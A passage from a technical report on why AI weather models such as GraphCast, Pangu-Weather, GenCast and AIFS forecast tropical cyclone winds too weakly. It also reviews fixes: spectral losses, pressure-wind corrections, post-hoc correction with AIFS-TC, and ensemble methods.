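|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics-based) | 6 to 8 knots | little or no bias up to day 8 |
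| Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, AIFS, FourCastNet v2 | 8 to 10 knots | less than 5 hPa |
| FengWu, Aurora | about 19 knots | about 10 hPa |
| FuXi | jumps by 6 knots at day 5 | about 10 hPa |

The wind errors in the table are average sizes, whether the forecast was too high or too low. The IFS's overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out, whereas the AI models mostly underestimated the wind. The errors also seemed larger when winds exceeded 41 knots, though few such cases remained beyond day three or four.

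Even a small bias matters, because wind damage rises roughly with the cube of wind speed. A forecast of 47 knots when the real wind is 49 understates the damage by about 12%. FengWu, Aurora and FuXi also moved storms too slowly from day four onwards, which could lead officials to expect dangerous winds later than they arrive. Dacre and colleagues concluded that forecasters should not use the current AI models to issue wind warnings.

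The design somewhat favoured the IFS, whose forecasts started from the same fine-grid analysis used as the truth, while the AI forecasts started from ERA5. That advantage should matter most on the first day, so it can't easily explain biases that grow for ten days.

### Tropical cyclones against the observed record

*TCBench* (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, 2026) scored six-hour to five-day forecasts of the world's 2023 tropical cyclones against IBTrACS. It tested AIFS, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2, two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, and the physics-based ensembles of the European Centre and the US weather service. One baseline was persistence, which requires no model and assumes that a storm will stay as strong as it is now.

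At short lead times, the raw output of every model was less accurate than persistence for both wind and pressure. Each model became useful only once the lead time reached between 24 and 48 hours. The US physics-based ensemble tended to predict intensity best, but it was only slightly better than the best AI model.

When a model failed to produce a storm, the benchmark substituted a persistence forecast, which assumes no change. This allowed a comparison over the same set of cases, but a model that missed a storm received the same score as if it had forecast no change.

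Gomez and colleagues also tested whether the models could forecast rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in a storm's maximum wind within 24 hours. They scored the forecasts with the critical success index, which is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. Most models, including the physics-based ones, showed little or no skill. The exception was a statistically corrected version of Pangu-Weather, which caught some cases two to four days ahead. Because the test used yes-or-no forecasts, it doesn't show whether an ensemble could give reliable probabilities of rapid intensification.

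The physics-based ensembles were not trained on squared error, yet their raw intensity forecasts were also worse than persistence. Blurring caused by the loss function therefore can't be the only reason global models forecast hurricane intensity poorly.

Three faults can make an AI model's storms too weak. Its loss function may reward smoothing, the storms in its training data may be too weak, or the data may contain too few violent storms to learn from. Changing the loss function addresses only the smoothing directly.

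### Weakness that comes from the loss

Blur caused by the training loss should still appear when researchers compare a forecast with the kind of data the model learned from. It should also depend on how far ahead the model was trained to predict.

Dacre and colleagues found that the AI models forecast storms that were too shallow compared with a fine-grid analysis. The pressure bias did not change when they replaced that analysis with ERA5, the models' training data, which has about the same resolution as the models. They concluded that resolution was not the main cause of the bias.

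FuXi's results fit the second explanation. FuXi consists of three networks, which its developers tuned for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15. Its wind error doubled at day five, when the second network takes over. All three networks share a basic design, so the jump probably comes from tuning the second one for longer forecasts, which are less certain.

*WeatherBench 2* (2023), an older benchmark of many AI models, found that for most variables, small-scale variation dropped between lead times of six hours and three days, then stayed constant in most models. *WeatherBench 2* attributes this to the models having adjusted their blur to those lead times.

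Measurements also confirm that blur is an unreliable guide to uncertainty. Bonavita compared Pangu-Weather with the mean of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. At 12 to 24 hours, the ensemble members still agreed, so their mean was nearly as detailed as ERA5, but Pangu-Weather had already lost more fine detail than the uncertainty justified. At five days, when the weather was uncertain, Pangu-Weather had more energy than the ensemble mean in large weather systems, so it was not smooth enough to reflect the uncertainty.

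Pangu-Weather's developers trained it on absolute error, not squared error, but that loss also removes unpredictable detail.

Training with a loss that does not reward smoothing should remove most of this weakness, judging by Garg and colleagues' comparison and Subich and colleagues' retrained GraphCast.

### Weakness that comes from coarse training data

Each ERA5 wind value represents an area about 30 km across, but a hurricane's strongest winds may blow in a ring narrower than that. Averaging over the area lowers the peak, so even a forecast that matched ERA5 perfectly would understate the maximum wind. Researchers at Rice University found that Microsoft's Aurora model came closer to ERA5's range of cyclone intensities than Pangu-Weather did. But ERA5 itself tends to underestimate peak intensity, so a closer match does not make the storms realistic, according to Rice University's *AI weather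 models show promise for hurricane forecasts*.

GenCast, a Google DeepMind ensemble model, helps separate this problem from blur. Because it is a diffusion model, its individual members are sharp, but its cyclone winds are still too low. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues) attributes this, in its supplement, to gridded surface winds being too coarse to contain a cyclone's true maximum. Standard tracking software takes the highest wind on the grid, so it reports too low a value even when the forecast is sharp.

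The researchers corrected GenCast by estimating the wind from the storm's central pressure instead. The area of low pressure is broader than the ring of strongest wind, so a coarse grid represents it better. They started from the Atkinson–Holliday relation, an empirical formula from the 1970s. In its original form, with the central pressure p in hPa, it is

maximum wind in knots = 6.7 × (1010 − p)^0.644.

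The formula converts a pressure of 944 hPa to a wind of about 100 knots, and 957 hPa to about 86. Alet and colleagues adjusted its parameters to improve the fit, then compared the corrected and uncorrected winds. They had 1,157 forecasts to compare at one day ahead, falling to 211 at seven days. The correction significantly reduced the average error and the bias toward winds that were too low.

The method works only if a model's storms with lower pressure also have stronger winds, and they generally do. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked forecasts for the 2025 season by wind and by pressure, and found a correlation of −0.84 for GenCast, where −1 would mean that a lower pressure always came with a stronger wind. In the European Centre's operational analysis, the correlation was −0.88. GenCast's winds were too weak and its pressures too high, but the relationship between them was close to the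 one in the analysis.

The correction matters for an evacuation because underestimated winds can hide the danger even when an ensemble has the right tracks. If 20 of 50 members bring a hurricane with 80-knot winds over a town, but the grid shows only 55 knots in each, the forecast chance of hurricane-force wind (64 knots or more) there is zero instead of the correct 40%. Adding members would not help, because they would all have the same bias.

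A pressure-wind formula also cannot recover the strength of a storm that blurring has already weakened. Pangu-Weather's pressure of 986 hPa for Typhoon Doksuri converts to about 52 knots, roughly half the wind speed the formula gives for the real pressure. Developers could tune the formula to add more wind on average, but it would still give the same wind speed for a weak storm and for a violent one that the model has smoothed to the same pressure.

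Developers can also give a model better data. Google DeepMind trained its newer ensemble model, FGN, and an operational version of GenCast on ERA5, then fine-tuned both on the European Centre's operational analyses, which contain stronger storms. Chalumeau and colleagues tested them on 53 cyclones from 2025 that reached hurricane strength. Both still forecast weaker peak winds than the operational analyses at short and intermediate lead times, while the European Centre's physics-based ensemble stayed within 10%. The AI models' storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5, which suggests that the original training data still influenced them. The researchers did not test versions without fine-tuning on these 53 cyclones, so they could not measure how much fine-tuning had helped.

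Coarse data doesn't explain all of GenCast's bias. For 125 cyclones from 2021 to 2023, Chalumeau and colleagues compared the peak winds forecast by a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 with those in ERA5. They took each member's peak wind before averaging, so averaging didn't blur the storms, but the forecast peaks were still too weak at short and intermediate lead times. FourCastNet 3, an Nvidia ensemble model trained on the same data with a different loss, had a smaller average bias up to about six days. The training method therefore matters even when a model's individual members are sharp.

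Dacre and colleagues' wind results for the winter storms show both causes. The AI models' peak-wind errors were 3 to 6 knots smaller when measured against ERA5 instead of the finer analysis, and that difference reflects the coarseness of the data. The better models still underestimated peak winds by an average of 2 to 3 knots, a shortfall that came from the models themselves.

Changing the loss can remove only the part of the understatement that the model adds. The rest comes from ERA5, whose storms are too weak, and a network that reproduces ERA5 better also reproduces those weak storms more closely. Fixing this requires finer data, a correction such as the pressure-wind relation, or training on the observed strength of cyclones. WeatherNext Cyclones, the main subject of Alet and colleagues' work, uses the last of these. In their tests, intensity forecasts were systematically better when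 a storm's strength came from outputs trained on IBTrACS than when it was derived from the same model's weather maps.

### Weakness that comes from rarity

A network may also forecast a violent storm badly because its training data contained few or no storms like it. To isolate this cause, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed storms from a model's training data in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training record doesn't contain it. The researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet on ERA5, including one with all the data and one without the periods that had cyclones of Category 3 or above (winds of at least 111 mph). They then tested both on Category 5 storms, the strongest class.

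The two versions forecast everyday global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. Its training data included plenty of weaker cyclones, but it did not extrapolate from them. Both versions had the same network design, loss and data resolution, so the missing storms are the likely cause. The experiment also shows that a good global score does not rule out this failure.

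Other versions were trained without strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These kept some skill for Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because the network could apply what it learned from storms elsewhere. This is encouraging for a coast that has never had a Category 5 landfall, as long as such storms have occurred somewhere in the world. A hurricane stronger than any in the global record would be harder to forecast.

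A follow-up by Sun and colleagues (2026) on the record rainfall in Dubai in April 2024 supports this distinction. GraphCast forecast the storm more than a week ahead, although its training data contained nothing comparable for that region. The researchers attribute the success to "translocation", meaning that the network had learned from similar storms in other places. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms.

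Evidence from other kinds of record-breaking weather is broader but harder to interpret. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the European Centre's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models had larger errors at nearly all lead times. They forecast too few records, made hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and had larger errors when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Garg and colleagues, most of whom work for an energy trading company, derived a bias that grows in proportion to the size of the record. They reported the same pattern in ten AI models for two heatwaves and two severe cold spells between 2021 and 2023.

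Any imperfect forecast will look too weak if researchers pick out the cases that turned out extreme, so a bias that grows with the size of the event does not by itself prove that rarity is the cause. For example, if a forecast has a realistic amplitude and a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, and both follow a bell curve, the forecast will average 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 standard deviations above normal when the outcome is 4 above. A blurred forecast with the same correlation and the amplitude that minimises squared error will average 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24. Both shortfalls grow in proportion to the event, and the second is nearly twice the first, even though neither forecast has any special difficulty with rare weather.

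The fair test is therefore to compare an AI model with another model on the same events, as Zhang and colleagues did. The physics-based model did better in their study, but the AI models were deterministic ones that blur, so the result combines the effects of blur and rarity. Only the withheld-storm experiment separates the two effects, and it used a single AI model.

Results for newer ensemble models are more hopeful. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and the operational GenCast improved on the European Centre's physics-based ensemble by more around cyclones than over the globe as a whole. If the models failed whenever the weather became unusual, their advantage should have been smaller around cyclones. But the score combines a storm's position with its strength, and the forecast peak winds were still too weak. The study also did not test storms unlike any in the training data.

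Rare storm behavior can also make track forecasts less accurate. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did poorly on the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Evacuation orders for these storms are also the most likely to cover the wrong stretch of coast.

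Changing the loss, for example by giving more weight to extreme winds, could help with events that are rare in the training data, but it can't supply examples of events that are missing. Artificial storms might. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model steered it into the US East Coast on a path much like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The pair produced similar results from four other Atlantic hurricanes and list training data among the possible uses. Such storms would be useful for training only if the model generating them gets their strength right, and an AI model trained on ERA5 could pass on the same weak winds.

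## Experiments: changing the loss or correcting the output

Training with a different loss should remove the weakness that squared error adds to AI forecasts. Correcting the finished forecast can also make up for coarse training data. Researchers have tried both, and the most informative experiments change only one thing.

### A loss that scores strength and pattern separately

Subich and colleagues, who work for Canada's weather service, rearranged the formula for squared error at each scale:

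MSE = sum over all wavenumbers of [(√P(forecast) − √P(truth))² + 2 × √(P(forecast) × P(truth)) × (1 − C)].

As before, P is the variance and C is the coherence between forecast and truth, both at a single scale. The amplitude term, before the plus sign, is zero when the forecast has a realistic amount of detail. The coherence term, after the plus sign, is zero when the forecast pattern lines up exactly with the real one. But the coherence term also contains the forecast's variance, so a model that can't line up the pattern can still reduce the term by weakening the pattern.

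The adjusted loss closes this loophole by using the larger of the two variances:

adjusted MSE = sum over all wavenumbers of [(√P(forecast) − √P(truth))² + 2 × max(P(forecast), P(truth)) × (1 − C)].

Weakening the forecast now leaves the coherence term unchanged and increases the amplitude term. In the earlier case with a correlation of 0.6, a forecast with an amplitude of 0.6 had a lower ordinary squared error than a full-strength one, 0.64 compared with 0.80. Under the adjusted loss, the blurred forecast scores 0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96, while the full-strength one still scores 0.80. Exaggerating the amplitude to 1.2 also raises the loss, to about 1.19. The loss is lowest at the real amplitude, however low the coherence. The formula also has no weights to tune.

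### The retrained GraphCast

Subich and colleagues continued training a published version of GraphCast with the adjusted loss, first on single six-hour steps and then on forecasts of up to three days. This took about 26 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), whereas training a model of this size from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They used data from 2016 to 2021 for the further training and data from 2022 for testing.

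The original model's five-day forecasts were missing a quarter of the real variance at a wavelength of 1,250 km, which the researchers took as the model's effective resolution. They give 160 km for the retrained model, but that figure marks the opposite fault, too much energy at smaller scales. The improvement is large, but it can't be called eightfold because the two figures measure different faults.

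The researchers also repeated the extra training with ordinary squared error and with absolute error. Both versions stayed too smooth, although absolute error gave somewhat sharper forecasts at wavelengths between 250 and 1,250 km. The new loss, not the additional training, therefore restored the fine detail.

For winter storm Eunice, which struck north-west Europe in February 2022, the original GraphCast's forecast three and a half days ahead was too weak and too smooth. The retrained version's forecast was closer to the storm's real strength. When the researchers filtered both forecasts to bring out features of 800 km and smaller, the structures were very similar but stronger in the retrained forecast. In this case, the original network had already predicted much of the pattern, and retraining mainly restored its amplitude.

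The researchers compared tropical cyclone forecasts from the summer of 2022 with observations in IBTrACS. Storms were too weak even in the European Centre's operational analyses, which served as training data. The original GraphCast's storms were weaker still, and the gap grew with lead time. The retrained model's storms stayed about as strong as those in the analyses. The new loss thus removed the weakening that the model had added, but not the weakness already in the training data. It did not change position errors.

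Surface winds followed the same pattern. At North American weather stations in winter, 2% of observed wind speeds exceeded about 22 knots, while 2% of those in the analyses exceeded about 19 knots. The retrained model's five-day forecasts had strong winds about as often as the analyses, while the original model's winds were too weak throughout the range, especially in summer. This comparison checks only how often strong winds occur, not whether the model forecasts them for the right place and day.

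### Spread, and what got worse

Forecasters can build a makeshift ensemble from a deterministic model by combining forecasts for the same moment that started at different times. Subich and colleagues combined nine runs started 12 hours apart. The members from the retrained model differed more from one another, which was an improvement because ensembles from deterministic AI models usually have too little spread. They scored the ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome and is lower for better forecasts. The CRPS fell by about 5% for five-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather.

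However, the version retrained on absolute error improved that score almost as much, by about 4%. For the east–west wind about 1.5 km above the ground, it beat the adjusted-loss version at all three reported lead times, and at five days the adjusted-loss version was no better than the original model. The ensemble results are therefore weaker evidence for the adjusted loss than the sharpness results are. Combining older and newer runs is also a poor substitute for a proper ensemble, because the members aren't equally accurate.

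Besides the excess of small-scale energy, which the researchers call noise, two things got worse:

- Rainfall scores fell at short lead times. Rain is patchy and never negative, so it suits a description in waves badly.
- The error of the ensemble mean rose at early lead times, where the smoothing in the original model had been an advantage.

A version retrained only on six-hour steps had more spread but also more noise, and its five-day forecasts were less accurate. Training on longer forecasts is therefore still useful with the adjusted loss, although it brought back a little smoothing at intermediate scales.

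### Similar losses in other models

Developers had already tried to prevent blur by changing the loss. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines a conventional solver for large-scale motion with a neural network for processes such as clouds. The loss for its deterministic version had three parts. The first was squared error, with more of the small scales filtered out at longer lead times so that it did not penalise the model for misplacing unpredictable features. The second compared the forecast's power spectrum with the real one, and the third penalised persistent bias.

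Subich and colleagues object that nobody can tell whether NeuralGCM's sharpness comes from this loss or from its physics solver, which produces fine detail by itself. An experiment by Kochkov and colleagues partly resolves this. They trained a coarse NeuralGCM on plain squared error and kept the solver. Its root-mean-square error improved by several percent, but its spectrum deteriorated as the forecasts lengthened, so the solver alone was not enough to keep the detail.

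Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, independently tested a version of the adjusted spectral loss on a model that the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute had built on a grid of about 104 km. Root-mean-square error rose by only a few percent, and the forecasts kept realistic variation over a much wider range of scales. For Hurricane Ian, the version trained on squared error greatly underestimated the peak winds about 1.5 km up. The version trained with the spectral loss predicted the peaks more accurately from about five days ahead, but neither version made the central pressure low enough.

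The loss also changed the relationship between wind and pressure. In three-day forecasts of the strongest storms of 2022, the squared-error version more often predicted pressure that was too low and wind that was too weak for the same storm, which makes little physical sense. With the spectral loss, storms whose pressure was too high also tended to have winds that were too weak. Corrections that estimate a cyclone's wind from its pressure, like the one for GenCast, depend on that relationship.

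Dunstan and colleagues tested two more changes separately:

- **Wind speed and direction.** Scoring speed apart from direction removes the incentive to weaken a wind whose direction is uncertain. The researchers gave speed five times the usual weight. The low bias shrank, but the very strongest winds were still too weak, and errors in direction grew when the wind was strong.
- **Horizontal gradients.** Scoring how quickly each quantity changes from place to place almost eliminated a honeycomb pattern that the network's internal mesh had left in the forecasts. The spectral loss had not removed it. But root-mean-square error got worse.

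A final version with all three changes kept their benefits, and its squared error was very similar to the original's. This suggests that a model can produce sharper forecasts with little loss of accuracy. But such a coarse grid leaves out most of the detail that would incur a double penalty, so a finer model could lose more accuracy.

Weather services have begun to accept larger average errors in exchange for sharper forecasts. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the US model AIGFS, which is based on GraphCast and entered service in December 2025, uses a spectral loss to improve its forecasts of hurricane intensity. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that the second version of the European Centre's deterministic AIFS is less smooth than the first and has a slightly larger root-mean-square error, but they consider its forecasts more useful.

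Canada has also found a use for an AI model that still blurs. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) describes a hybrid system in which an AI forecast gently steers the large-scale weather in a physics-based model, which computes the smaller patterns. In workshop slides, Separovic, one of Subich's co-authors, lists an AI model trained on squared error for this role and a version trained with the adjusted loss for further exploration.

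### Shorter training with the same loss

Developers can also reduce blur without replacing squared error. In *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) trained three models closely resembling AIFS and compared their forecasts of tropical cyclones worldwide from 2022 to 2024. All three were first trained on ERA5 to predict six hours ahead. One had no further training, and the cyclones in its forecasts were clearly too weak within 12 hours. The other two were trained further on the European Centre's operational analyses, one with six-hour steps only and the other, like the operational AIFS, with forecasts of up to three days.

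The model trained on three-day forecasts predicted tracks well but made cyclones far too weak. The six-hour model kept most of the gain in track accuracy, and beyond 36 hours it predicted central pressure better than the physics-based IFS. Cyclone Mocha reached an observed pressure of 944 hPa in May 2023. Four days earlier, the six-hour model had forecast 946 hPa, the IFS 959 hPa and the three-day model 971 hPa.

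This agrees with the theory that a model averages over the uncertainty within its training range, since that uncertainty is small at six hours. The six-hour model's stronger cyclones came at the expense of accuracy in large-scale weather, although it still did better than the IFS. Its sharp cyclones also don't mean that the track is certain, as the earlier example of dividing steering currents showed.

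*Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) found that training FastNet on longer forecasts reduced squared error up to seven steps, or 42 hours. Beyond that, the model's forecasts became blurrier without becoming more accurate.

### Predicting the average or drawing a sample

All these models give one prediction for each starting state, whereas a diffusion model can give many. Ding, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation*, using problems where they controlled the randomness.

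One experiment used a toy system that jumps at random between a fixed number of states, with set odds for each jump. One small network learned to predict the next state as a single number by minimising squared error. Another learned the probability of each possible next state. With 100 states, their root-mean-square errors were almost identical, at 0.579 and 0.577, but only the second network recovered the odds. With three states, at −1, 0 and 1, the squared-error network predicted that 0 would be followed by 0.75, a value the system can never take. The test is partly circular, because a single number can't express a set of odds, but it shows that two models with almost the same error can differ greatly in how much information they give about risk.

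The other experiment used a turbulent flow in which two layers of fluid slide past each other and roll up into vortices. Ding and colleagues ran 200 simulations from the same initial state, with tiny random disturbances along the way. They trained a deterministic network and a diffusion model with the same internal design. The deterministic network had the lower validation error, 0.0904 against 0.1089, but its vortices faded as the forecast went on. Individual diffusion forecasts stayed close to the real spectrum.

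The average of ten diffusion forecasts looked like the deterministic forecast and had nearly the same spectrum. This directly supports the claim that squared error leads a network towards the mean of the possible outcomes. The simulated flow lacks the moist convection that drives hurricanes, so the two may match less closely in real storms, as they did for tropical rainfall in AIFS.

### Correcting the storm afterwards

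Retraining does not fix the part of storms' weakness that comes from coarse data. Correcting the output can target the observed strength of storms directly, without changing the weather model. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Cambridge and the European Centre, describes such a correction for the deterministic AIFS. An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and trained the system in a few hours under the direction of one scientist.

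AIFS-TC predicts the errors in AIFS's forecasts of a cyclone's maximum wind and central pressure, and corrects the forecasts by those amounts. Each correction is a weighted average of predictions from two models, with a weight of 0.6 for a set of decision trees and 0.4 for a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. Each tree is trained to reduce the errors left by the previous ones, and the set uses 112 numbers that describe the storm and its surroundings. The network uses 33 of those numbers, along with wind, temperature, humidity and the height of pressure surfaces around the storm at four levels of the atmosphere.

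The inputs include the storm's recent observed position and strength, which can help the system tell a weak cyclone from a violent one that AIFS has smoothed to the same pressure. A pressure-wind formula can't make that distinction.

The researchers trained the system on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and kept 2025 as a test year. They gave cases of rapid intensification double weight in training. The table gives the average size of the error in maximum wind, in knots, over lead times from 12 hours to seven days. For FNV3, Google DeepMind's cyclone forecasting model, it uses the ensemble mean.

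| Cyclones of 2025 | AIFS | AIFS-TC | FNV3 | National Hurricane Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide (70 storms) | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | no forecasts |
| North Atlantic and East Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapid intensification in those two basins | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

The differences between AIFS-TC and its two competitors are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison slightly disadvantages the official forecasts, because the National Hurricane Center issues them before the two AI forecasts are available.

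Worldwide, the average bias fell from −28.8 knots to −1.9. The original bias was almost as large as the average error, so AIFS nearly always forecast winds that were too weak. Such a consistent error is comparatively easy to correct. In the North Atlantic, the bias had been −39.7 knots, enough to make a 100-knot hurricane look like a tropical storm. AIFS-TC reduced it to −4.0.

Rapid intensification remains difficult to forecast. In the European Centre's own account, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) put the corrected error at about 23 knots. This is slightly above the figure in the paper, but both are less than a third of the original error. The paper also reports a remaining bias of −19.5 knots, so nearly all the corrected forecasts for these cases were still too low. The official forecasts had almost the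 same bias, −19.7 knots. Some of this bias comes from selecting cases by their outcome, but whatever its cause, the shortfall is just as dangerous for a county preparing for a weaker storm.

The test also covered only one season, and its Category 5 results for the two American basins come from just two storms. In the Southern Hemisphere, AIFS-TC's winds were still 9.7 knots too low on average.

AIFS-TC corrects only two numbers for each storm, not the wind map, so officials can't use it to find out how far hurricane-force winds extend from the centre. That distance affects both the wind in a particular town and the storm surge. AIFS-TC also doesn't give a range of outcomes, though Maier-Gerber and colleagues plan to train it on the ensemble version of AIFS so that it can. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) presents a related correction for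 Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2 that already produces well-calibrated probabilities of a cyclone's strength up to five days ahead. A town also needs to know the chance that the storm will reach it, which those probabilities don't cover.

### One storm in one place

A sharper deterministic forecast shows only one outcome. In the two-town example, the adjusted loss penalises the weakened map with 60 knots at both towns, so training favours a map with a full-strength storm at one of them, say A. Officials in B see 20 knots on a realistic map, although they face a 50% chance of a hurricane. A correction like AIFS-TC could raise the wind of a storm that was too weak, but it would leave the storm at A.

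Changing the loss can make a forecast storm look more realistic without putting it in the right place. Retraining GraphCast gave its five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian a more realistic strength but did not clearly improve its position. The position error of up to about 125 km is roughly the distance from Ian's landfall to the mouth of Tampa Bay. Training FastNet on gradients produced a smooth and physically plausible forecast of Storm Ciarán, which struck north-west Europe in November 2023, but at long lead times the storm's centre was far to the west of the real one.

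Ding and colleagues argue that any single map is overconfident, whichever loss the model was trained with. Subich and colleagues likewise treat sharpness and a good ensemble as separate problems. A single run of a physics-based model has always had this limitation too, which is partly why forecasters run these models many times. If officials in town B had only one map, the blurred one, which shows 60 knots there, would give them more reason to prepare than the sharp one, which shows 20.

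## Tests on past weather: adding uncertainty to a blurred model

A model that gives one forecast for each starting state can still yield probabilities if the range of outcomes comes from outside the model. Researchers have produced that range by varying the starting state, the network or the starting time, and by fitting distributions to a model's past errors. Much of this work dates from 2023 and 2024, and several developers have since trained models that generate their own ensembles. But the probabilities in official US hurricane forecasts are still based on errors in past forecasts.

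### Starting one network from many states

Forecasters add small changes, called perturbations, to their best estimate of the starting state and run the model from each altered version. The runs give realistic odds only if the perturbations are about as large as the real uncertainty and the differences between runs grow about as fast as real errors.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather failed an extreme test of this growth. They shrank the European Centre's estimate of the uncertainty in the starting state to a thousandth of its size. In ICON, a physics-based model with a grid fine enough to simulate thunderstorms, the variance between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where rain was falling. In Pangu-Weather it doubled only about once a day, a slow rate typical of large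 weather systems. The fast growth, known as the butterfly effect, limits forecasts to about two weeks however good the observations are, while growth as slow as Pangu-Weather's would imply no limit.

In 2026 Selz and Craig repeated the test on six AI models, and none reproduced the effect consistently. Pangu-Weather and Aurora again showed no fast growth. GraphCast and GenCast showed some, but it did not follow the rain, and the researchers attributed it to numerical noise. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

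In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the missing fast growth to coarse training data rather than to blurring, which is an obvious possible cause. They trained networks of the same design, all minimising squared error, on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks reproduced the fast growth when trained on all the variables at short intervals, but not when trained on just the slow variables at long intervals. However, the networks that reproduced it forecast the slow variables about seven times worse.

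Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps had useful skill for 9.3 days and no fast error growth. The version with one-hour steps had fast error growth, some of it at scales where ERA5 contains almost no variation, and its skill lasted only 2.0 days. Restoring the butterfly effect could therefore make a forecast worse.

The failure matters less for evacuations than it may seem. Errors in today's starting conditions are about a thousand times larger than the perturbations in the test, and errors of that size grow slowly from the outset in physics-based models too. Selz and Craig see no sign that the missing effect harms everyday forecasts, though they mention possible exceptions, including tropical cyclones turning into mid-latitude storms. The test covered a single starting date in June 2021, and most of its measures were global, so it provides little evidence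 about how errors grow around a hurricane.

Perturbations of realistic size have problems of their own. Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, made 50-member ensembles from Pangu-Weather for every day of 2022 and scored them over Europe. They tried three kinds of perturbation:

- random noise, drawn separately at each grid point
- the starting states of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble
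- scaled differences between two past weather maps from the same month of different years.

For east–west surface wind two to five days ahead, Pangu-Weather's CRPS (lower is better) was 1.39 metres per second with random noise, 1.54 with the European Centre's starting states and 1.03 with differences between past maps. The European Centre's own ensemble scored 0.96. All three Pangu-Weather ensembles had too little spread for surface wind and temperature.

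The poor result for the European Centre's starting states is surprising, because they are the most carefully constructed of the three. They differ systematically from ERA5, which was used both to train Pangu-Weather and to score its forecasts, and Bülte and colleagues suspect that this mismatch caused the poor result. The spread of this ensemble also shrank during the first 24 hours. A network that smooths a weather map can also smooth away small differences between two maps. Differences between past maps cover larger areas, and the researchers think this is why they grew faster.

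### Combining networks that disagree

Perturbing the starting state does not account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) represented that uncertainty in *Huge Ensembles Part I* by training the same network 29 times from different random initial weights. Each copy minimised squared error over a single six-hour step but ended with different weights, so the copies' forecasts differ slightly at every step, and the differences build up as the forecast gets longer. In a trial with up to 34 copies, adding more than about 29 did not increase the spread of the forecasts.

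They also perturbed the starting states, using an older technique from physics-based forecasting called breeding. A few time steps before the forecast began, they added random noise to the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface and ran the network with and without it. They scaled the difference between the two forecasts to a set size, added it to the next observed state, and repeated the process. Slow-growing patterns shrank relative to faster ones in each round, so the final perturbation consisted mostly of the fastest-growing errors. For each of the 29 networks, they added the perturbation to the starting state to make one member and subtracted it to make another, giving 58 members.

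The ensemble needed both multiple networks and perturbed starting states. Using 29 networks without perturbations produced too little spread at short lead times, when errors in the starting state matter most, while using one network with many perturbations produced too little at three to five days. Combining them brought the spread/skill ratio close to 1 at longer lead times, though it remained too low for most variables early on. Mahesh and colleagues tuned the design on weather from 2018 and then tested it on 732 forecasts from 2020, so tuning alone does not explain the good calibration.

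The AI ensemble was slightly less accurate than the European Centre's ensemble for temperature, humidity and the height of the 500 hPa surface. Its CRPS lagged by 12 to 18 hours, so a four-day forecast was about as good as the European Centre's forecast for half a day or so later. The two were equally accurate for surface wind.

Mahesh and colleagues had avoided training on longer forecasts, and the blur did not increase with lead time, but every member still had less fine detail than ERA5 at every lead time. In the summer of 2023, the ensemble's five- and ten-day probabilities of unusual heat were about as reliable as the European Centre's. Its ten-day forecasts of extreme wind were unreliable when they gave a probability above 50%. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated over the whole globe but poorly calibrated for the events that matter in an evacuation.

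AI models need so little computing that the same method can produce far larger ensembles. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) ran 7,424 members for each day of that summer. If the true chance of an event is 10% and the members are independent, a 58-member ensemble will typically estimate it at between 6% and 14%. With 7,424 members, the typical error is about a third of a percentage point. That precision would help an official whose plan calls for action at 10%, as Lee County's reportedly did. But a larger ensemble can't correct a bias that all its members share.

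### Forecasts started at different times

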